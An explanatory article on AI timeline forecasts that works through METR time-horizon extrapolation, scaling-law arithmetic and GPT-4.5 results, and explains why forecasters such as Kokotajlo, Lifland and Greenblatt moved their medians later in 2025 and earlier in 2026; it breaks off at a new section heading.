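# The 2025 evidence behind later AI timelines, and which forecasting assumption each finding affects

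## AI timelines, medians and the quantities that set the date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Most forecasters spread their probability over many dates and then quote one, usually the median, which is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. During 2025 several prominent forecasters moved their medians later, and early in 2026 some of them moved back. The evidence they cited included the results of very large training runs, the price of running models for hours at a time, trials of AI coding tools, and figures on revenue and jobs. A finding can be sound and still have little bearing on an arrival date, so it helps to know which quantities determine the date.

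A forecast also depends on its milestone, and dates for different milestones are not directly comparable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks two milestones. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The first milestone, the automated coder, arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second and more demanding one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other forecasters ask when AI will fully automate AI research, which includes choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding them.

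Much of the 2025 evidence concerns how AI developers use computation ("compute"). In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to whether it succeeded. Developers pay for both stages once. Inference compute is the computation used each time somebody runs the finished model, and it grows with the time the model spends "thinking" before it answers. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, described companies scaling up one use of compute after another, moving on whenever the returns dwindled.

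### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems come close to fully automating coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Many readers mistook the title for the group's confident prediction, or at least for their median forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the remaining 42% spread over later decades. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is early 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Timeline forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone can slip by decades but cannot arrive before today.

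According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting of the AI 2027 scenario began in early 2024, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that the team still saw 2027 as close to the modal year.

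After the group released a new forecasting model in December 2025, several newspapers added to the confusion by comparing the old most likely year with the new model's output at median parameters and reporting a delay. That output comes from running the model once with every input at its median value, and it can differ considerably from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Measuring how far a forecaster moved requires comparing medians for the same milestone.

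### From a time horizon to a date

The simplest way to get a date starts from a measurement by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. That interval between doublings is the doubling time. The forecaster then picks a required horizon, the one a model must reach before it can do the milestone's work. If the doubling time stays constant,

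$$\text{time to milestone} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

where the logarithm simply counts the doublings still to come.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR (2026) put its horizon at 214 minutes in a January 2026 table. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees finish onboarding and start to produce economic value at around that point. A working month is 10,020 minutes, or about 47 times GPT-5's horizon, so reaching it would take about 5.5 doublings.

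In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research expected AI time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. At that rate, 5.5 doublings take 2.6 years, ending in early 2028. At the older rate of 207 days, they take 3.1 years. If the milestone requires a time horizon of a 2,000-hour working year instead of a month, it takes about 3.6 more doublings, or 1.7 more years at 170 days each.

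The table shows how many years after GPT-5's release AI would take to reach each of three required horizons. The 89-day and 131-day columns use METR's measured doubling times since 2024 and since 2023, respectively.

| Required horizon | Doublings | 89 days | 131 days | 170 days | 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
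| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.1 |

(These are dates as they looked from August 2025. Models have since moved well past GPT-5: when AXRP recorded the Lifland interview, METR's latest figure was about 14 hours.)

The doubling time affects the forecast date more than the starting time horizon does. METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes, but at 170 days per doubling, that fourfold range shifts the working-month date by only a year, from 2.0 to 3.0 years out. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings needed, so it grows with the distance to the milestone. Shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 89 brings the working-month date forward by 1.8 years and the working-year date forward by three years.

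The required horizon has the least evidence behind it of any input. Lifland told AXRP that people "disagree wildly" on how capable an automated coder needs to be. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his required horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about nine months at 170 days per doubling.

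His requirement also specifies an 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or roughly another year. This gap also helps explain why Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's forecast, put one-month tasks at 80% success about four years away, rather than the 2.6 years in the table. He started from METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5, 138 minutes, and added a factor of five for reliability. That gives 8.5 doublings, which take about four years at 170 days each.

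His median for the gap between that point and full automation of research engineering was around two years. If the time horizon doubles every 170 days, a two-year gap delays the date as much as requiring a horizon twenty times longer. Forecasters who agree about METR's graph can therefore end up years apart solely because they estimate this gap differently.

### What sets the doubling time

The doubling time summarises several things that could each change. Training-compute growth is the yearly factor by which the computation behind the largest models rises. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computation produce a more capable model. Forecasters multiply the two to get growth in "effective compute". Returns to compute are the capability that a given multiplication of computation buys, and here one can express them as the factor by which effective compute must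 grow to double the horizon. Then

$$\text{doubling time (in years)} = \frac{\log(\text{effective-compute factor per horizon doubling})}{\log(\text{training-compute growth} \times \text{algorithmic progress})}$$

In METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that training compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that algorithmic progress was running at 5-fold a year in January 2026. He calls his inputs "basically educated guesses". At those rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and a 170-day doubling time implies that each horizon doubling requires about a 3.3-fold increase in effective compute.

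If training-compute growth slowed to 2-fold a year, the horizon doubling time would lengthen from 170 days to about 189. At 1.25-fold, the slowest rate Kwa assumes and one he applies only to the late 2050s, it would lengthen to about 238 days, and a horizon of one working month would be 3.6 years away instead of 2.6. Weaker returns to compute would also slow progress. If each horizon doubling required a 5-fold increase in effective compute instead of a 3.3-fold one, the doubling time would be about 229 days. These estimates hold the rate of algorithmic progress fixed, which is generous because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

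Growth in AI inputs will quite likely slow at some point. 80,000 Hours argued that 2028 to 2032 may be the decisive period, because at current growth AI would be using a huge share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by 2032, and training a single model after one more scale-up might cost $1 trillion or more. Lifland made a similar point about compute and research staff on AXRP.

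AI could also bring the date forward by speeding up the research that produces algorithmic progress. This research speed-up, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research as a whole, is normally smaller than coding uplift, the factor by which they speed up programming work. In Kwa's model, if AI takes over half of all research tasks and does them in negligible time, people can put all their hours into the other half, which effectively doubles human labour. But research also depends on compute, so with the weights the METR note gives to labour, doubling it raises the rate of algorithmic progress by only 7% to 27%. A research speed-up of 1.2 would shorten the doubling time only modestly, from 170 days to about 151.

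But ideas also get harder to find, which Kwa's model represents with an exponent between 0.3 and 1. At 0.5, once algorithms are a hundred times more efficient (under three years' work at 5-fold a year), researchers need ten times the effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. Some of the speed-up from AI therefore only keeps progress from slowing. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the two inputs that delayed the date most were this exponent and how slowly capability gains turn into automated tasks. The other inputs had modest effects, and he got dates after 2036 only by setting those two to pessimistic values.

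The doubling time could also change even if all these inputs stay constant. Lifland puts 90% probability on the time horizon growing faster than exponentially in effective compute. He reasons that an AI able to do hundred-year tasks would need few new skills to do five-hundred-year ones, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many. If each doubling takes 1% less time than the one before, starting from 170 days, the horizon reaches a working year about two months sooner than with a constant doubling time. If each takes 10% less, it gets there nearly a year and a half sooner. Greenblatt put only 10% to 15% on a strong version of this effect appearing before AIs can do one-month tasks, while Kokotajlo put about 35% on it. The data so far can't settle the question. Kwa objected that this one parameter could shift the AI Futures Project's forecast date for an automated coder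 from 2028 to 2049, so he left time horizons out of his own model.

METR's measured doubling time already reflects any changes in its causes during the measurement period. If returns to pretraining weakened during 2024 and 2025 while the horizon kept doubling on schedule, then something else, such as RL or longer thinking, made up the difference. The weakening pushes a forecast later only if gains from that replacement are going to run out.

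### Cost, and whether current methods suffice

The formula leaves out the affordability lag, which is the delay between a model first doing a task at any price and doing it more cheaply than a person. METR measures whether a model succeeds at a task, so its results don't include this lag. According to 80,000 Hours, some agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) may already cost hundreds of dollars per hour, about as much as a human software engineer. A forecaster whose milestone requires AI to replace engineers has to add the lag to the formula's answer, unless the milestone already accounts for it, as in the AI Futures Project's model, which counts a success only if the AI works at least as efficiently as a human would.

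The other is the chance that current methods are not enough, however far developers scale them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in June that it was hard to get normal humanlike labour out of language models because they lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job over months as a new employee does. Kwa replies, in effect, that companies have already scaled pretraining, several kinds of RL and inference in turn, and that one or two more such dimensions could keep progress going. He thinks any reasonable model gives superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, there is no breakthrough in model design, and laboratories find nothing new worth spending on.

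Unlike the other quantities, the chance that current methods stall far short of the milestone changes which percentile of the formula's distribution of dates gives the median. If a forecaster puts that chance at 20%, the median is the date by which the formula gives a 62.5% probability of reaching the milestone, instead of 50%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. If the chance is 40%, the formula's probability has to reach 83%, which puts the median deep in the distribution's slow tail. At 50%, the formula no longer determines the median.

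Evidence is best judged by identifying which quantity it changes, and by how much, before asking whether the median should move. METR's revision of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes is a change of 0.6 of a doubling, which brings the forecast date forward by less than four months. Few people's medians are precise enough for that to matter. Kokotajlo's revision of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about fourteen months over the 9.1 doublings from GPT-5's horizon to one working year. The same test applies to coding uplift and revenue, which the AI Futures Project added in August 2026 as separate ways of forecasting coding automation.

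Expectations for AI progress in 2025 were unusually high, and the year disappointed them. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which combine RL with long thinking, did much better than their predecessors at mathematics, science and programming. Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that o3's results in December 2024 were well beyond what people had anticipated. Many also hoped that RL on tasks with checkable answers would carry over to messier work, which would have rapidly increased general ability with little extra effort. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In March Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a prediction that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticised in detail. Greenblatt himself had thought there were reasonably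 compelling arguments for a jump, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August.

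## Which forecasters moved later in 2025, and the reasons they gave

Forecasters' dates soon reflected the year's disappointment. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying* post listed the AGI medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland had stated since 2018, usually with the reason each gave at the time. Greenblatt published revised probabilities in August 2025. 80,000 Hours reported how the answer to a long-standing question about the first general AI system changed over the year on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

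| Forecaster | When | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (AGI median) | February 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work; the pretraining slowdown in the background |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | 2028 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's post |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | End of 2029 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
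| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | About 2030 | December 2030 | None listed |
| Lifland (AGI median) | July 2025 | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to the group's model; a trial in which AI tools slowed developers down |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| Greenblatt (full automation of AI research) | August 2025 | 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by the start of 2033 | About 15% and 45% | No unusually fast progress in 2025 |
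| Metaculus (first general AI system) | During 2025 | July 2031 | November 2033 | None, as it is a pooled forecast |

The AI Futures Project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. On that convention, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026. Lifland's moved later by about as much between April 2025 and January 2026, when he put it at January 2035. Both medians had earlier moved much further in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo's fell from something like 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

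A forecaster's median moves later when a year passes without AGI, even if there is no other new evidence. If a forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving during 2025 and it didn't, the new median is the date that used to be the 55th percentile. For a median as close as Kokotajlo's, this probably accounts for a few months of the shift.

### Moves that came from watching AI progress

Kokotajlo's February move relied the least on 2025 data, partly because the year was only a few weeks old. He said the main reason was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument, which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. It starts with a forecast of when AI will max out a hard benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds time for each difference between that benchmark and the real job. This raises the level of capability the forecast requires without changing the assumed rate of progress. Kokotajlo added that he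 probably found the argument convincing because events from before 2025, like the pretraining slowdown, had shaped his intuitions.

His August move was the largest of the four, at about a year and a half, and it followed a conversation with Greenblatt. In the August post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave three reasons for thinking full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 less likely:

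- He gave only about a 25% chance that AIs would manage one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, since the time horizon would have to double much faster than he expected. At the start of 2025 he had thought this much more likely.
- Getting from there to full automation of research engineering would probably take substantially more than a year.
- Getting from automated engineering to automated research might take another three months to a year and a half.

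Only the first reason depends on what happened in 2025. The other two are judgements about how much work remains once AIs do well on benchmarks, and he could have made them in January.

Greenblatt's probability for the years before 2029 fell by ten points. Five of those points went to 2029 to 2032, which rose from 25% to 30%, and the other five went to 2033 or later. His median slipped by perhaps a year, while the chance of a very early date fell by nearly half. He had given some probability to a jump in 2025 that did not happen, and most of his remaining timelines ending before 2028 needed a breakthrough that broke the trend.

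He also saw an argument for earlier timelines. METR's measurements for 2025 were on or somewhat above the earlier trend, which makes it safer to extrapolate a fast doubling time over many years and so should raise the probability of automation by 2033. He thought this mattered, but less than the lack of a jump. A forecaster who had never expected a jump could reasonably have moved earlier on the same evidence.

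One reader objected that Greenblatt might be reading too much into a single release. OpenAI may have wanted GPT-5 to match its competitors with the smallest and cheapest model that would do, in which case GPT-5's performance is weak evidence of what the company could build. The objection is fair for GPT-5 but weakens the argument only a little, because Greenblatt relied on models from the whole year. Larger training runs and more RL had not produced a jump at other companies either.

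In November, Kokotajlo moved his forecast about half a year later, writing that things seemed to be "going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". His August and November moves account for about two of the three and a half years he added. He did not say how much of either move came from progress in 2025, and the August move also reflected Greenblatt's views about the remaining gaps, so two years is an upper estimate of the effect of 2025 progress.

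### Lifland and the repairs to the model

Lifland gave two reasons for moving his forecast in July from 2031 to 2033. One was a set of corrections to the model that the group had published alongside *AI 2027*, and the other was "downlift", the finding from a METR trial that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. He did not say how much each contributed.

Corrections to the model could explain most of Lifland's July move without the trial. In April the model's two variants had medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder. After the group updated the model, the new variants gave 2029 and 2030. That shift of about two years matches Lifland's, though he never simply adopted the model's output and the match may be a coincidence. A critic writing as titotal also pointed out mistakes that the group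 had not yet fixed, and Lifland came to think it plausible that fixing them would move the model's median significantly. His July move also reversed his April one, when his median came forward from 2032 to 2031 partly because the uncorrected model gave such early dates. His July median was therefore only one year later than his December 2024 median.

His November move to 2035 came from early results of the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December. Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than its predecessor's. The group attributed a significant part of the difference to smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. In the older model, AI that could do part of the work already sped up research considerably, which brought forward the date of full automation. This effect was much smaller in the new model.

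According to 80,000 Hours, the first round of modelling had also left out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and including it added one to two years to the forecast. Correcting that omission did not require any 2025 benchmark results, but new evidence and model corrections are not always easy to separate. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the scenario began. That estimate is a direct input to the model, and one would base it on findings such as the developer trial.

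In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, well after the model's, because he allowed for the model being flawed or incomplete. By January 2026 his median for coding automation seems to have moved only about a year and a half, to around the end of 2031, so he had in effect already made about half of the correction by intuition. That month he put the automated coder 1.5 years later than the new model did. He put AGI 1.5 years earlier than the model, which leaves out AI's effect on chip research and on the wider economy.

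At most two years of Lifland's four-year shift came from 2025 data, and quite possibly much less. A reader who adopted later timelines because Lifland did would mostly have been copying a change in how one model treats research speed-ups.

### Metaculus, and forecasters who gave other reasons

The Metaculus figures are hard to check. A copy of the question (Anthony, 2020) from around the end of October 2025 shows a median of June 2033, and a copy stored on 26 February 2026 by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, shows April 2033. 80,000 Hours gave a figure of November 2033 in an episode recorded between those dates, on 29 January, so that figure may have been a short-lived peak.

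The median at the start of 2025 is less certain. One undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows 1,499 forecasters and a median of April 2030. Another copy shows 1,421 forecasters, so it is older, and a median of November 2031. The July 2031 figure lies between the two and is plausible for some day around the start of 2025. If the median was April 2030 early in the year, it moved more than three years to reach June 2033. If it was July 2031, it moved just under two.

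Either way, the forecast clearly moved later, but the shift is small compared with its uncertainty. The middle half of the October 2025 distribution spans nearly seventeen years, from October 2028 to June 2045. A pooled median also changes when different people take part, and it doesn't include the forecasters' reasons.

Reasons from outside these groups were mostly about how useful AI is. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that he had moved later because training on checkable problems had not carried over to messier tasks, which he had seen as one route to very rapid gains. 80,000 Hours also listed the cost of longer thinking, the inefficiency of RL and the lack of learning on the job that Patel had stressed. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told *The Guardian* in January 2026 that many people had pushed their dates back as they realised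 how uneven AI performance is. Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site, relayed the interview. Murray also said real-world inertia would slow complete social change. This affects forecasts of when AI transforms society, but has little effect on forecasts of when a company can automate its own coding.

### Forecasters who stayed put or moved earlier

Anthropic kept its forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 for powerful AI, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt, replying for Redwood Research, put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%. He read "powerful AI" as requiring a list of capabilities, including fully or almost fully automating AI research, and proposed counting the prediction as wrong if AI clearly lacked any of them by the start of July 2027. It was also unclear how confident Anthropic was, because "We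 expect" sounds like more than 50%, but other statements by the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used words like "could".

Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 by compressing the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would speed up Anthropic's research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, and would automate research engineering by December. He himself expected a speed-up of around 2 times by early 2027. Anthropic had mostly not supplied intermediate tests of its forecast, and this schedule provides some.

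Some of the best-known sceptics moved their forecasts earlier over the same period. 80,000 Hours cited an article in which Helen Toner pointed out that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who used to think human-level AI was decades away if it came at all, now thought it was probably about ten years off. So the range of opinion narrowed, and it was mainly people with short timelines who lengthened them in 2025.

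### The return in 2026

By February 2026, experts were shortening their timelines again, according to a note 80,000 Hours added to its January episode. The shift came after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spread widely over the winter. 80,000 Hours warned that the shift was probably going too far, as the previous one had. It also doubted that the underlying technology had sped up, since models may simply have become useful enough for people to adopt them widely, which can feel like acceleration even when progress is steady.

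The AI Futures Project moved its medians to earlier dates in April. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Most of Kokotajlo's change came from adopting a shorter doubling time and a lower required horizon. He based the doubling time on measurements of newer models and the required horizon on his impression of one of them, so this change, like the earlier move to later dates, mixed observation and judgement.

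Greenblatt moved earlier too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he wrote that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check now seemed to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was still only half or a third as long as on METR's.

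The August update moved the group's dates only slightly but changed how it estimated them. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028, very close to his April median. His estimates from time horizons and revenue were similar, which is encouraging, though he chose the inputs to all three.

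In August the group also began to state its forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for government intervention or other deliberate slowdowns. Some of the small shortening in August may therefore come from the new definition, which may also affect comparisons with 2025 medians.

A much bigger revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also put the chance of full AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, roughly back to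 where Kokotajlo stood in January 2025.

The biggest reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI itself, though METR called that share uncertain. Eighty per cent of the 0.9 gain is about 0.7, which gives the research speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Even the parameters Kokotajlo had chosen in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

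This evidence challenges the assumption that had added the most time to forecasts in 2025. The December 2025 model's forecast was years later than its predecessor's, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research only modestly before automating coding. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is far higher than the model assumed. Many others had also assumed a modest speed-up. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). The acceleration METR measured begins in October 2025, so it does not contradict Greenblatt's reading of that year up to August.

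The new date is uncertain. METR studied one company, and its estimate of AI's share rests partly on judgement. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly, said errors were possible, and had not worked out why their model had been wrong. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Amodei was publicly calling for one at the time.

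Anthropic's prediction now looks much less implausible than it did to Greenblatt in 2025. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model told METR, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, well above the 5 times that Greenblatt's schedule has for September. But these self-reports come from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without human help, and Greenblatt's schedule has AI automating research engineering by December.

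## Large training runs and the returns to pretraining

In 2025, arguments for later AI timelines often started from pretraining. For years developers had improved their models mainly by training bigger ones on more text, and from late 2024 the press claimed that this had stopped working. Several of the largest models to date then disappointed users or were not released. How much this should change a forecast depends on how much improvement researchers expected from larger runs, and they had published formulas for that improvement years earlier.

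### What the scaling law predicted

Researchers score pretraining by the loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the piece of text (the "token") that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and found that the loss was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.050. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The gains were small but very regular, so researchers could predict the performance of an expensive model from cheap ones. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), that is why the law became so influential.

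Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and concluded that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Their fitted curve was somewhat off because their fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the curve again. With rounded coefficients, the result is:

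$$L(N,D) \approx 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor that scaling cannot remove, and the other two shrink as the model and its training text grow. The best ratio under this fit is about 20 tokens per parameter, and a training run takes roughly $6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform. Together with the fit, these give the effect of each tenfold increase in compute, calculated here with the unrounded coefficients.

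| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2.032 | |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by about a third less. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 14.8% to 15.3%. The runs behind the fit used at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the whole table is extrapolation, and the exact losses depend on the training text. But the shape of the curve was public by 2022, so it should have surprised nobody in 2025 that a tenfold larger run lowered the loss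 by less than the previous one.

Customers pay for what a model can do rather than for its loss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on a hard science test called GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Each further 12-point gain therefore takes ten times as much compute. The open question in 2025 was whether the next tenfold increase was still worth the cost, and most of the evidence came from three models.

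### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model to date and declined to give its size or training compute. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, where each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the middle values gives a cost of around $390 million. The low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, but all three estimates are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

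By the chip estimate, GPT-4.5 would have used between 4 and 22 times GPT-4's compute, with a middle value close to 10. This comparison relies on leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which suggest that GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and on Epoch AI's Josh You, who told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good. The result fits with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, placing the model at the "next order of magnitude" at launch. Epoch AI estimates with low confidence that Claude 3 Opus, which had similar training compute to GPT-4, used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 probably used around 10²⁶.

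Customers paid heavily for the extra size. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists prices of $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, 15 and 10 times his figures for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) gave the ratio as 30, presumably because it used a later, lower price for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company published scores for the new model beside those of GPT-4o and of o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

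| Test (score, %) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests, and by a lot on factual recall, but a much smaller model trained to reason beat it easily at mathematics and bug fixing. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the kind of query, which is a modest margin for a model that cost at least ten times as much to use. OpenAI wrote that it was considering whether to keep selling GPT-4.5 to developers. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI (2025) described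 GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and placed it below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

The GPT-4.5 system card also reports a time horizon of about 30 minutes, which METR estimated from quick experiments on an early version of the model. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, which implies about five and a half minutes for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was therefore about 2.5 doublings ahead of GPT-4 after just under two years. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, it would have been about 3.5 doublings ahead, so it was roughly one doubling, or seven months, behind the frontier trend. METR used software tuned for o1, which may have lowered GPT-4.5's score.

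Chen did not think GPT-4.5 was a bad result for pretraining. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, he said that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection. Chen was not a neutral judge, but an outside analysis supported his view. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated how scores rise with compute from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of each other. Since Meta had little time to improve its methods between them, differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. When tmychow extrapolated this trend from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute, GPT-4.5 fell on the trend or above it.

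This check rules out a collapse in returns, but it could miss a smaller decline. The Llama curve holds methods constant, while OpenAI had almost two years to improve its methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Better methods should have put GPT-4.5 well above a curve that counts only compute, so a score close to the curve could mean that returns weakened.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-5

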